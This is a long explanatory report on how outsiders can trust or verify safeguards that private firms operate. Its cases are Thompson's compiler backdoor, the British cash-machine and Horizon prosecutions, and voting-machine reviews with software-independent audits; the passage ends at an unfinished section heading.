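# Trusting or verifying the safeguards of automated systems run by private firms

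## What it means to trust or to verify a safeguard

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit a harm. Examples include a bank card's PIN, a rule that two managers must sign a large transfer, and a filter that stops an AI model from answering requests for weapon designs. Security writers usually call such measures "controls". Private firms run many safeguards for people who never see them at work, and most outsiders know of a given safeguard only because the firm says it exists and works. In this report, a "stated safeguard" is one known only from the firm's claim.

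People trust a safeguard when they rely on it without evidence of their own that it works. The safeguard is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it. Verifying it means gathering evidence that does not depend on the firm's word. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies. A week of attempted break-ins by hired testers gives some assurance, and a mathematical proof about a short piece of code gives much more, though only about that piece.

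Security engineers also call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security policy, the statement of what the system must prevent. A night guard with keys to every room is trusted in this sense even if he is a thief, because he can compromise the building's security. Engineers therefore consider it bad news when a system has many trusted parts. Whether a system is secure also depends on what its policy requires. Butler Lampson, in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, compares "secure" with "legal". An act can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States, and a system can only be secure relative to somebody's needs. A firm that calls its product secure without stating the policy has not yet made a claim that anyone could check.

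### The security mindset

Security professionals tend not to take safeguards on trust. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known description of this habit in *The Security Mindset* (2008). One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier, which owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He argues that engineers ask how to make a thing work, while security people ask how to make it fail, and he blames neglect of the second question for bad voting machines, payment cards and medical devices. He recommends reading advertisements and essays the same way, by asking what an unscrupulous writer could have done. This step is essential when a firm describes its own safeguards, because the firm itself might want the reader to believe something false.

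Readers of the essay objected at once that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one recalled that Henry Petroski had written a whole book to that effect. Another commenter gave what is probably the right answer. Engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people study failures that somebody brings about on purpose. (The same commenter granted that the accidents are often far more likely.)

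Years without an incident are decent evidence that a safeguard prevents accidents, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack, particularly if nobody has yet had a reason to try one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a numerical example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs at a billion a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Attacks, unlike earthquakes, also become more frequent as a system becomes more valuable. Fred Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, treats this incentive as specific to attacks.

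Within a week of Schneier's essay, the computer scientist Ed Felten observed in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* that security people dislike even failures that seem to hurt nobody. His example was donotreply@donotreply.com, an address companies put on automatic emails when they wanted no answer. The companies did not own donotreply.com. Somebody else registered it and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out which messages might end up there, or by deciding that sending mail to an address it did not control was a bad idea whatever the consequences. Felten preferred the second course because it works even for people who are not clever enough to foresee the attack.

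Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, from the fuller security mindset, which means looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions. To protect a computer's file of user passwords, an ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, encrypts it, and hides the encryption key somewhere else, perhaps with six more keys behind it. But an attacker who has reached the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other keys add little. A better designer stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results, so security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. The designer still protects the disk as a second line of defence.

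The dialogue makes many claims about who has the talent for this kind of thinking, with little support beyond Yudkowsky's own experience, and he admits that the two-part division is his own. His method is more useful: he advises writing down the story on which a belief in the system's safety rests, and rewriting it until it contains only plain facts. For example, "Nobody can guess the password" is a hope. A more factual version is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means roughly a thousand trillion equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses must then be broken down into further facts: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, no attack lasts longer than a month, and no attacker opens more than 300,000 connections at once. If the one-second limit applies to each connection, these figures allow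 about 800 billion guesses, less than a thousandth of the possibilities. An outsider can test or dispute each of these figures, whereas the original sentence gives them nothing to test.

### Keys, designs and secrecy

Firms that don't describe a safeguard most often say that a description would help attackers. Cryptographers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs complained that French professors were recommending ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could break in under an hour. He also wrote that during the Russo-Turkish war, an encrypted dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to decipher it without the key, and the son had the text within a few hours.

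Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must lie in the choice of keys alone and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system".

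Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. By "secret" he meant the tables, codebooks and devices that an army has to hand out to its officers, and he thought that any engagement might deliver a set to the enemy, even if nobody was corrupt. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the usual ways a design leaks. After a leak, the owner can replace a key far more easily than a design. Petitcolas extends the lesson to any security system, arguing that each secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to change.

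Under the principle, designers should work as though the method were public, but they may still keep it secret, as Petitcolas points out elsewhere. They can have good reasons for secrecy. A bank that published the exact spending patterns that set off its fraud alarm would show thieves how to avoid it. Publication can also help attackers exploit a weakness before the owner has fixed it. Kerckhoffs did not think it unpatriotic to expose weak ciphers, since France's enemies could exploit them anyway, but the same work explained a new way of breaking the ciphers then in common use, and foreign officers could read it too. Financial Cryptography (2004), a blog on the security of payments, went further and remarked that plenty of working systems get their security from obscurity.

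That last remark is true, but a system that nobody has seriously attacked also looks like a working system. The stronger argument for secrecy is that it delays attackers, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows for that. A bank can treat its fraud thresholds much as a cryptographer treats a key, keeping them few and secret and changing them often, while letting reviewers see how the alarm works. Outsiders should worry when a firm can say nothing about a safeguard without weakening it, because that safeguard depends on keeping its design secret. Kerckhoffs called this dependence the principal defect of the ciphers of his day.

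### Thompson's compiler

Suppose a firm goes to the other extreme and publishes every line of its software. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), explains why even this may not be enough. People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler then translates the source into a binary, the instructions the machine runs. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, hid a flaw in the compiler and explained in three stages how he did it.

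He began with an old programmers' game, writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist and can include any amount of extra text.

The second stage concerns a compiler written in the language it translates. C programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab character. A compiler that does not yet support "\v" cannot translate it, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles that. The new binary handles "\v" correctly. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", and every later compiler will inherit the number from the one before it, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

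In the third stage Thompson used this inheritance to do harm. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and, while translating it, add a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change. So he added another, built on the self-copying program, which recognised the compiler's source and inserted both changes into the result. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, the clean compiler source produced a corrupt compiler, which put a back door in the login program even though the login source was also clean.

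Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user who runs code from people she has no reason to trust. He could have played the same trick with other program-handling software, or with a processor's microcode, where it would be nearly undetectable. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system.

David A. Wheeler's later doctoral dissertation describes a way to detect the attack. The checker uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the source of the suspect one, then uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output, bit for bit, with the suspect binary. A difference that she cannot explain reveals the hidden code. The test assumes that the second compiler does not contain the same flaw, which is a much weaker assumption than trusting the first compiler outright. Reproducible builds address a related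 part of the problem by letting anyone confirm that a running program came from the published source. For a firm's safeguards, this means that evidence about a document, even a complete and honest one, is only indirect evidence about the machine.

### What a firm's word is worth

A little probability shows how much a given piece of evidence should move an outsider. Let her begin undecided, with a 50% belief that a safeguard works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, says

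odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the safeguard works ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not).

Now the firm announces that its safeguard works. If it would announce this whether or not the safeguard worked, both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 50%. She needn't think the firm is lying, because an honest firm that had never tested the safeguard would make the same announcement.

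Passing an audit is stronger evidence if faulty safeguards tend to fail it. If an audit passes 95% of sound safeguards and 20% of faulty ones, the ratio is 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, and a pass raises her belief from 50% to about 83%. Someone who began at 10% would reach only about 35% on the same result. The table shows some variations. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance if the safeguard works | Chance if it does not | Belief, starting from 50% |
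|---|---|---|---|
| The firm says it works, and would say so regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The firm says it works, but would admit one fault in five | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| The audit passes it | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The audit fails it | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| The audit passes it, but one audit in four is a rubber stamp | 96% | 40% | 71% |
| Two independent audits pass it | 90% | 4% | 96% |

The last row depends heavily on the auditors being independent. Two auditors who run the same test and miss the same faults are nearly equivalent to one auditor, for the same reason that seven hidden keys are nearly equivalent to one key. The row above it matters more in practice, because an outsider who learns that a safeguard passed an audit seldom knows how often that auditor passes faulty ones. Without that number, she cannot tell how much confidence the pass justifies.

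### Well-placed trust

That difficulty leads to the main objection to checking, which is that it never ends. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) lists people employed to catch wrongdoing, such as auditors, examiners and the police, and asks whether each of them is trustworthy in turn. She finds no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians. Every guarantee rests at some point on trust. Nobody has time to test their own tap water, medicines and bank, and anyone who hires a tester has to trust the tester instead, just as a user of Wheeler's method has to trust a second compiler. This applies especially to AI companies' safeguards, because their auditors are few and new.

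O'Neill also thinks that checking can do damage. British schools, hospitals and universities had by then spent years under targets, league tables and audits. She argues that officials had chosen indicators that were easy to measure, and that professionals had learned to work towards them. Schools had a reason to pick the easier exam board, and hospitals had a reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. She also expected little from transparency, which can overwhelm people with information they have no means of assessing. In her view, trust is undermined by deception rather than secrecy, since many secrets can be kept without deceiving anyone.

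O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and not the rest, so her argument does not support taking firms at their word. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the aim of having more trust stupid, citing the investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Deciding whom to trust takes judgement about whether a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill says this kind of trust grows out of active inquiry: tracing a claim to its source, asking questions and seeing whether the answers hold up. She uses the word "trust" more broadly than a security engineer would, since for her a person who has made inquiries and still lacks proof is trusting. Instead of box-ticking, she recommends independent judgement by people with the time and experience to assess the evidence, which describes a good security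 review fairly well.

The security engineers and O'Neill disagree only about how much checking is worthwhile. Both want evidence that outsiders can use, and both accept that it cannot provide certainty. The security engineers have the stronger case where someone profits from a safeguard's failure or from hiding that failure, and O'Neill has the stronger case where checks have become mere paperwork. Trusting a verifier instead of the firm can still be an improvement, provided that the verifier loses something by being wrong and has nothing to sell to the firm.

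O'Neill also suggests that those who want to be believed should make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. In terms of the table, this promise carries information that a slogan does not, because a shop with bad socks could not afford to make it. This approach is harder to apply to safeguards. A buyer can see a hole in a sock, but a bank customer who loses money through a faulty safeguard may be unable to show that it failed. A promise to refund proven failures then costs the bank very little.

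## British cash machines and the Horizon accounting system

Around 1990, some British bank customers found cash-machine withdrawals on their statements that they were sure they had never made, known as "phantom withdrawals". The banks answered that a machine paid out only to somebody with the right card and PIN, so the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have robbed her. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described some of the consequences in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). In 1985, for example, a court convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father. She had pleaded guilty because her lawyers told her that she had no defence. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error and nobody had stolen anything.

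### How the cash machines failed

In 1992 a large group of customers jointly sued the banks in the High Court, and their side hired Anderson as an expert. His later slides, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), give the figures as 2,000 people, 13 banks and £2 million in refunds. To find out how the machines could go wrong, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements, searched the published literature and drew on his earlier work designing cryptographic equipment for the industry. Because he was gathering failures for one side of a lawsuit, his collection does not show how common each kind was. But a few confirmed cases are enough to refute the banks' claim that such failures did not happen at all.

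Bank staff were responsible for many of the thefts. A clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The theft was harder to notice because the bank's software left out of a customer's mailed statement any item already shown on a cash-machine statement. When the customer did complain, the bank did not believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. In Scotland, a maintenance engineer fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded customers' PINs and account numbers, then made his own cards.

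The banks countered that if their computers were at fault, disputed withdrawals would turn up at random around the country. Most took place near the customer's home or work, so they concluded that the customer must have been careless with the card. But a thief who works at the local branch also uses local machines. Either cause would produce roughly the same pattern, so by the reasoning in the previous section, the pattern was weak evidence of carelessness.

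Outsiders also committed fraud. Two men in Winchester stood in cash-machine queues, watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. This worked because the bank printed the full account number on the receipt. Several years earlier, a sacked technician had used the same method to steal over $80,000 in New York. The bank that was the main British victim stopped printing the full number only in mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.

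Hardly any of these thieves broke a code. In the system that most banks used, a computer encrypted the account number with a secret key and turned the first four characters of the result into digits. Anderson gives an example in which account 8807012345691715 yields 0224. The bank then added a second number, 6565, digit by digit, to give the customer the PIN she wanted, 6789. A thief would have had to find the key to calculate other people's PINs.

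There were much easier ways to steal money than breaking the encryption. One large bank encrypted each PIN without linking it to the account number and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip. A thief could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. Another institution gave all its customers the same PIN through a programming error. It took a long time to notice because its strict secrecy rules prevented employees from seeing any PIN except their own.

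Anderson concluded that designers had assumed highly skilled attackers and nearly faultless operation, when most thieves were opportunists who exploited blunders. Only two of the more technical attacks on his list had caused any losses, and he thought both could equally well be called blunders. He blamed a lack of feedback. Banks and governments kept their failures to themselves, so the next designer made the same mistakes. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators from the airline, the manufacturer, the insurer and the pilots' union all examine the wreckage, and other pilots hear what they found.

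Ordinary errors were a separate problem. In June 1992 the minister responsible for banks said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During the lawsuit, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the true rate was nearer 1 in 10,000, since branch staff turned complainants away and many customers never noticed a stray debit. At that rate, about one in four customers who used a machine weekly for fifty years would experience an error. His guess might be too high, but the official rate rose about 44-fold with no change in the machines, only because someone was in a position to press the banks about it.

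### The prosecution of John Munden

In September 1992 John Munden, a police constable near Cambridge with nineteen years' service, came home from a holiday in Greece and found six withdrawals from his Halifax Building Society account that he did not recognise. When he complained to his branch, the Halifax was satisfied that its computers were secure, so it concluded that his complaint was dishonest and reported him. He was soon facing trial for attempting to obtain money by deception. *Card Fraud and Computer Evidence* (Anderson, 1994) describes the hearing from Anderson's own notes. He was the defence's expert witness, so his account is detailed but partisan.

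A Halifax Building Society manager with no technical training told the magistrates that the society was satisfied with its systems. Under questioning he admitted that it had 150 to 200 other "unresolved" transactions from the previous three or four years. The main technical witness had written the core of the system in 1971 and still ran it. He had looked for fault records on the central computer, found none and gone no further. He had not investigated the other disputes because nobody had asked him to. He said that a software error could not create a false transaction, because any error would make the program crash. The branch could not produce the records that would have shown whether the cash in the machines matched the transactions, and the cameras had not been working.

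There was some evidence against Munden. One of the withdrawals came from a machine inside his own branch, and only his wife could give him an alibi. Two weeks before the withdrawals, she had lost a court case over furniture that had not been paid for, and she had not told him. But the branch manager testified that Munden seemed to believe his own complaint.

The prosecutor asked Anderson what else could have happened. Anderson had no answer because he had joined the case only three weeks earlier and had never examined the Halifax's systems. The magistrates convicted Munden in February 1994. In effect, Munden had to explain a fault in a machine he was not allowed to examine. The Halifax relied on a designer who was assessing his own design and found nothing wrong with it.

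Munden appealed. *Request for IBM mainframe programmer* (Moss, 1994) passed on Anderson's emails about what followed. The Halifax had commissioned a long report from its auditors, KPMG Peat Marwick. According to Anderson, the auditors reasoned that the Halifax had controls against every cash-machine fraud they could think of, so Munden must have made the withdrawals. The defence then obtained a court order giving Anderson access to the Halifax's computers, records and procedures. He thought there was an 80% chance that the Halifax would refuse to comply. By this time Munden had suffered a burst ulcer and his wife had attempted suicide.

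Anderson described the outcome in the RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter on computer failures. The defence tried for nine months to enforce the order and failed, so the judge barred the prosecution's computer evidence. At the appeal in July 1996, prosecutors tried to use bank statements anyway. Judge John Turner refused them too, holding that when a case depends on computers, "the defence must have access to test" whether anything made them fallible. The prosecution had no case without computer evidence, and Munden went free.

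Munden was acquitted because the judge made access to the system a condition of using the evidence. The defence never got to examine the system, and the acquittal did not establish who had taken the money. Anderson reports in *Liability and Computer Security* that the same demand for access had already ended two other prosecutions, in which banks withdrew rather than hand over their manuals and audit reports. He concedes that the demand works just as well for guilty defendants, which Scotland Yard's organised crime squad had complained about.

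### Who has to prove what

The Civil Court of the City of New York had faced the same question in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980). Dorothy Judd sued to recover $800 that a cash machine had recorded as withdrawn on two afternoons. She produced a letter from her employer stating that she had been at work both times. Citibank produced printouts, and a branch manager testified that nobody, including bank employees, could retrieve a customer's code from the computer. Judge John Marmarellis observed that nobody could cross-examine a printout, and that the bank's own witness had described malfunctions in the system. He declined to impose "an unmeetable burden of proof" on a credible witness contradicted by a machine, and ruled for Judd.

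Anderson reads the case as a ruling that a bank may not claim to be infallible, but the opinion is narrower, since a bank with better evidence could still win. The Federal Reserve's rules went further and, as Anderson describes them, required a bank to refund a disputed electronic debit within 30 days unless it could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

British bankers predicted that such a rule would lead to a very large number of false claims. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. Banks put cameras on the machines in places where the risk was higher, such as New York and Los Angeles. A photograph is the right kind of evidence because it bears on the disputed withdrawal rather than the general quality of the system.

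In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson drew the general lesson that a party able to protect a system will take more care if it also bears the losses. American banks had to pay for fraud, so they guarded against it. British, Norwegian and Dutch banks could leave the loss with the customer, so they grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. On the simplest version of the theory, American banks should have spent more on security than British banks, but Anderson had found that they spent less. British banks commonly used hardware security modules, sealed computers that handle PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. In 1994 he suggested that British banks wanted the modules mainly so that they could cite them in disputes with customers. In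 *Security Economics* he recalls that the difference in spending continued to puzzle him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the consequences. On this view, American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively.

An explanation offered after a surprising result deserves less credit than a prediction. The comparison also relies on Anderson's 1993 survey, which did not sample the two countries comparably. British losses are especially hard to know because a bank that blames its customers for frauds does not count those cases as fraud. The evidence from inside particular banks is better. The Scottish engineer stole expecting his employer to ignore complaints, which it did. At another bank, managers abolished the rule that two people must jointly handle unissued cards and PINs. Losses rose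 tenfold, and nobody in the affected departments was willing to risk their career by objecting.

In Norway, where the customer had the burden of proof, banks had spent millions on cards with chips and insisted that no debit could appear without the real card and PIN. A thief in Trondheim then took 18,000 kroner with a stolen card whose limits should have stopped him at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to pay the rest. But the limits were part of the same system, so their failure was good evidence that something in its software did not work as the bank believed.

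### Horizon

The largest British scandal of this kind involved Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office demanded that they make up the difference. Many were prosecuted for theft or false accounting, mostly by the Post Office itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money was often also the investigator and the prosecutor.

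A fault that came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how Horizon could create a false shortfall. A sub-postmistress was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when her screen appeared to freeze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery again with each press. Her accounts then showed £24,000 more than she had received.

Sub-postmasters also suspected that somebody else could change their accounts. The Post Office told them and journalists for years that nobody could do this remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon support at Fujitsu, testified that engineers there could and did. This mattered a great deal in the criminal cases, because a false entry is much weaker evidence against a sub-postmaster if Fujitsu's staff could also alter her accounts.

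Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office. He found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, in some cases making it look as though the sub-postmaster had made the entry. He held that the original system was "not remotely robust", that its 2010 replacement was better but still had many faults, and that the version in use at the time of the trial was far more robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors throughout, and the Post Office had resisted disclosing it.

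*Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (Dillon, 2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds of them by statute in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that its data were always accurate. He reported that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves.

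### The presumption that computers work

The sub-postmasters had a legal disadvantage that Munden did not. Computer Weekly explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts in England and Wales went back to an older common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. Stephen Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes the presumption as rebuttable, meaning that it holds until somebody produces evidence to the contrary.

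The main reason for the change was cost. Computers now produce some of the evidence in almost every prosecution, including phone records, card payments and the times on photographs. If prosecutors had to prove that each computer worked properly, trials would take longer and cost more, usually over records that nobody seriously doubted. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had also argued that large systems were becoming too complex for anyone to certify. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data.

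The presumption can be harmful even if computers are extremely reliable, because overall reliability does not settle an individual dispute. A payment system that handles ten million transactions a day and makes one error in every ten million would leave an average of one customer a day with a wrong account, or 365 a year. If half of them notice and complain, there are about 180 justified complaints. If another 180 customers complain dishonestly or because they have forgotten a withdrawal, half of all complaints are justified, even though the system gets 99.99999% of its transactions right. If 1,800 customers complain without cause, the share falls to one in eleven.

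The reliability figure is the same in both versions, so a court cannot use it to determine which version it is dealing with. A court that convicted every complainant based on that figure would convict about 180 honest people a year. The error rate that British banks eventually admitted was nearly 300 times higher than the one in this example. Averages are even less helpful with software because the same fault tends to recur under the same conditions, so a system that is nearly perfect across the country could still be wrong every week in one branch.

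The cost argument also overlooks that the presumption shifts the expense of proof from the prosecution to any defendant who disputes the record. That defendant must show that the computer did not work, usually without access to the logs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research group on AI in criminal justice, points to the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption and wants to move the burden to software developers and the prosecution.

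Courts could accept routine computer records by default and require the operator to open its files once a defendant disputes a record on which the case depends. Anderson's list of what to ask for in the cash-machine cases included audit reports, bug reports, security procedures, machine logs and seven years of complaints from other customers. A well-run operator already has most of these. The complaints are particularly useful because a defendant who knows only about her own shortfall cannot tell that hundreds of other people have reported the same thing.

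Restoring section 69 alone would probably not be enough. It was in force when magistrates convicted Munden on the word of the Halifax's staff, and when a court convicted the sub-postmaster Steve Marston in 1998 after he had used Capture, faulty Post Office accounting software that predated Horizon. Sunshine Radio's *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office bid to delay Capture scandal case* reports that his is one of three Capture convictions sent to the Court of Appeal by the official body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. Requiring the prosecution to prove its computer sound does little for a defendant if an employee's assurance counts as proof. Defendants also need a right to inspect the system and money for an expert to inspect it.

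In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), seeking views on changing the presumption. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The call closed that April, and the government that issued it has since left office. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed it as a "Closed call for evidence", with no outcome announced, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

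## Voting machines and audits that do not rely on the software

Voting machines are harder to check than cash machines because the ballot is secret. A bank links each withdrawal to an account, so a customer can spot a wrong entry on her statement. An election office must not record who voted for whom, and it can't give voters a receipt showing their choices, because they could then sell their votes. A voter will therefore probably never know if a machine records the wrong candidate.

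In 2000, disputes over punch-card ballots in Florida delayed the result of the presidential election for weeks. Congress then paid for new equipment, and many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. Officials could retrieve a machine's total again, but they had no separate record to compare it with. Laboratories had certified the machines without publishing their analyses, so the public had to rely on stated safeguards. Over the next two decades, many states came to rely less on assurances about the software and more on checking its results against paper records.

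### The Diebold code

In 2003 Bev Harris, who wrote a book on voting machines, announced that source code for the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen voting machine, had appeared on the internet. Diebold made the machine, and 37 states used the company's voting systems. Some vendors had argued that secrecy protected their machines, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Four computer scientists used the leak to test that argument on nearly 50,000 lines of code. They released their findings that July, and *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) is the final version.

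A voter started one of these machines by inserting a smartcard from a poll worker, and the machine marked the card as cancelled after she voted. The machine had no cryptographic way to distinguish a genuine card from a homemade one, so a voter could program her own card to ignore the cancellation and vote as often as she liked. Poll workers might notice more votes than voters, but the records would not show which votes were false, and one election official suggested that everyone could vote again.

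Insiders could also switch votes between candidates. Each machine held an unprotected file listing the candidates and recorded votes only by candidate number, so anyone who could swap two names in the file would give each candidate the other's votes.

Diebold published its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) two days after the date on the researchers' report. The company objected that the researchers had run an old version of the software on an ordinary PC. It said the real machines were locked and had no permanent internet connection, and that any results they sent by modem were unofficial. It also said that outside laboratories tested the software and that officials tested it again before and after each election. Diebold added that a programmer could hardly rig the code for a candidate, because the code referred to candidates by number and local officials filled in the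 names later.

Diebold's point about modems was fair, since Kohno and colleagues could not tell from the code whether the results sent by modem were official. But an attacker could use a forged card without a modem, and could swap the names after local officials had entered them. Diebold's other answers mostly described more safeguards that outsiders could not check.

Maryland and Ohio then hired three firms to examine the machines. According to Kohno and colleagues, the firms confirmed the findings and showed that many of the flaws remained in recent versions, including the machines that Maryland had just bought. One firm, RABA, carried out both the smartcard attack and the name-swapping attack in a mock election. The reviews also addressed a complaint in Diebold's *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* (2003) that one of the four researchers, Avi Rubin, had held a financial interest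 in a competitor. That interest was a good reason to have others check the findings, and the three firms had done so.

### California's review

Kohno and his colleagues had seen the code only because it leaked. In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, used her legal powers to demand access instead. She commissioned the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. One team for each system read the source code, and another tried to break in.

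David Wagner, who had led the source code work, summarised the teams' findings in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*. He reported serious security problems in all three systems. Sequoia had invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which turned "sekret" into "sekret" followed by a few fixed letters, and one of Diebold's passwords was "diebold".

The worst problem was that malicious code could spread from machine to machine. In Diebold's case, one person with no special access could start this by putting harmful data on one machine's memory card. When officials loaded the card into the county's computers on election night, the data would infect those computers. Before the next election, the computers would write new cards for every polling place, and the cards would infect the rest of the machines.

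According to *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007), the teams that attempted the break-ins deliberately ignored procedures, such as locks and supervision, that might have stopped them. Sequoia called this approach unrealistic (ABC News, *E-Voting OK With New Security*). The company was right that good procedures would make many of the attacks harder. But if one infected machine can spread the infection across a county, the procedures have to work at every machine, and mostly temporary poll workers carry them out.

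On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them, subject to conditions listed in Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties had to reinstall the software, remove modems and wireless connections, and check more ballots by hand in close races. They could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting, plus one per polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities. They also had to hand-count every vote cast on those touchscreens, which California law required to print a paper record.

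Bowen could also penalise a vendor that withheld access. Election Systems & Software, the fourth large vendor, failed to submit its Los Angeles system in time, so she withdrew the system's approval. She restored it, with conditions, only after a review. The former Diebold systems kept some form of approval until August 2019, according to the California Secretary of State.

The hand count was the most important condition, because it would produce the right total even if the reviewers had missed a flaw in the software. The other conditions fixed weaknesses they had found.

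### Software independence

A year before the California review, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, named this approach. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a system as software independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still contain mistakes or even malicious code, and the system only needs to let people discover a wrong result using evidence that the software did not control.

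A paper ballot provides evidence independent of the software if the voter checks it before casting it. Officials can later compare the paper ballots with the machine's total. Reading the login program's source would not have revealed Thompson's hidden password, but a corrupt compiler cannot change a ballot already marked in pen. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software independent if officials can detect a software-caused error in the result and correct it without holding a new election. The law partly determines whether officials can use a paper record to make that correction. Some states might treat the paper as the official ballot, while others might accept it only as evidence of an error.

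They did not think that testing could replace this evidence. In parallel testing, officials cast practice votes on some machines on election day and compare the machines' totals with the votes they entered. If they find a fault, they still do not know whether it affected the real election. They can also miss faults that appear only in particular conditions. Rivest and Wack give the example of a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be run again.

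Paper ballots also have problems. A blind voter may need software to read her printed ballot back to her, so she still has to rely on it. Officials must also keep the ballots secure, because an honest count of boxes that someone has tampered with will produce the wrong result. But ordinary observers from rival parties can check that the boxes are locked up and that the ballots are counted properly.

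### How a risk-limiting audit works

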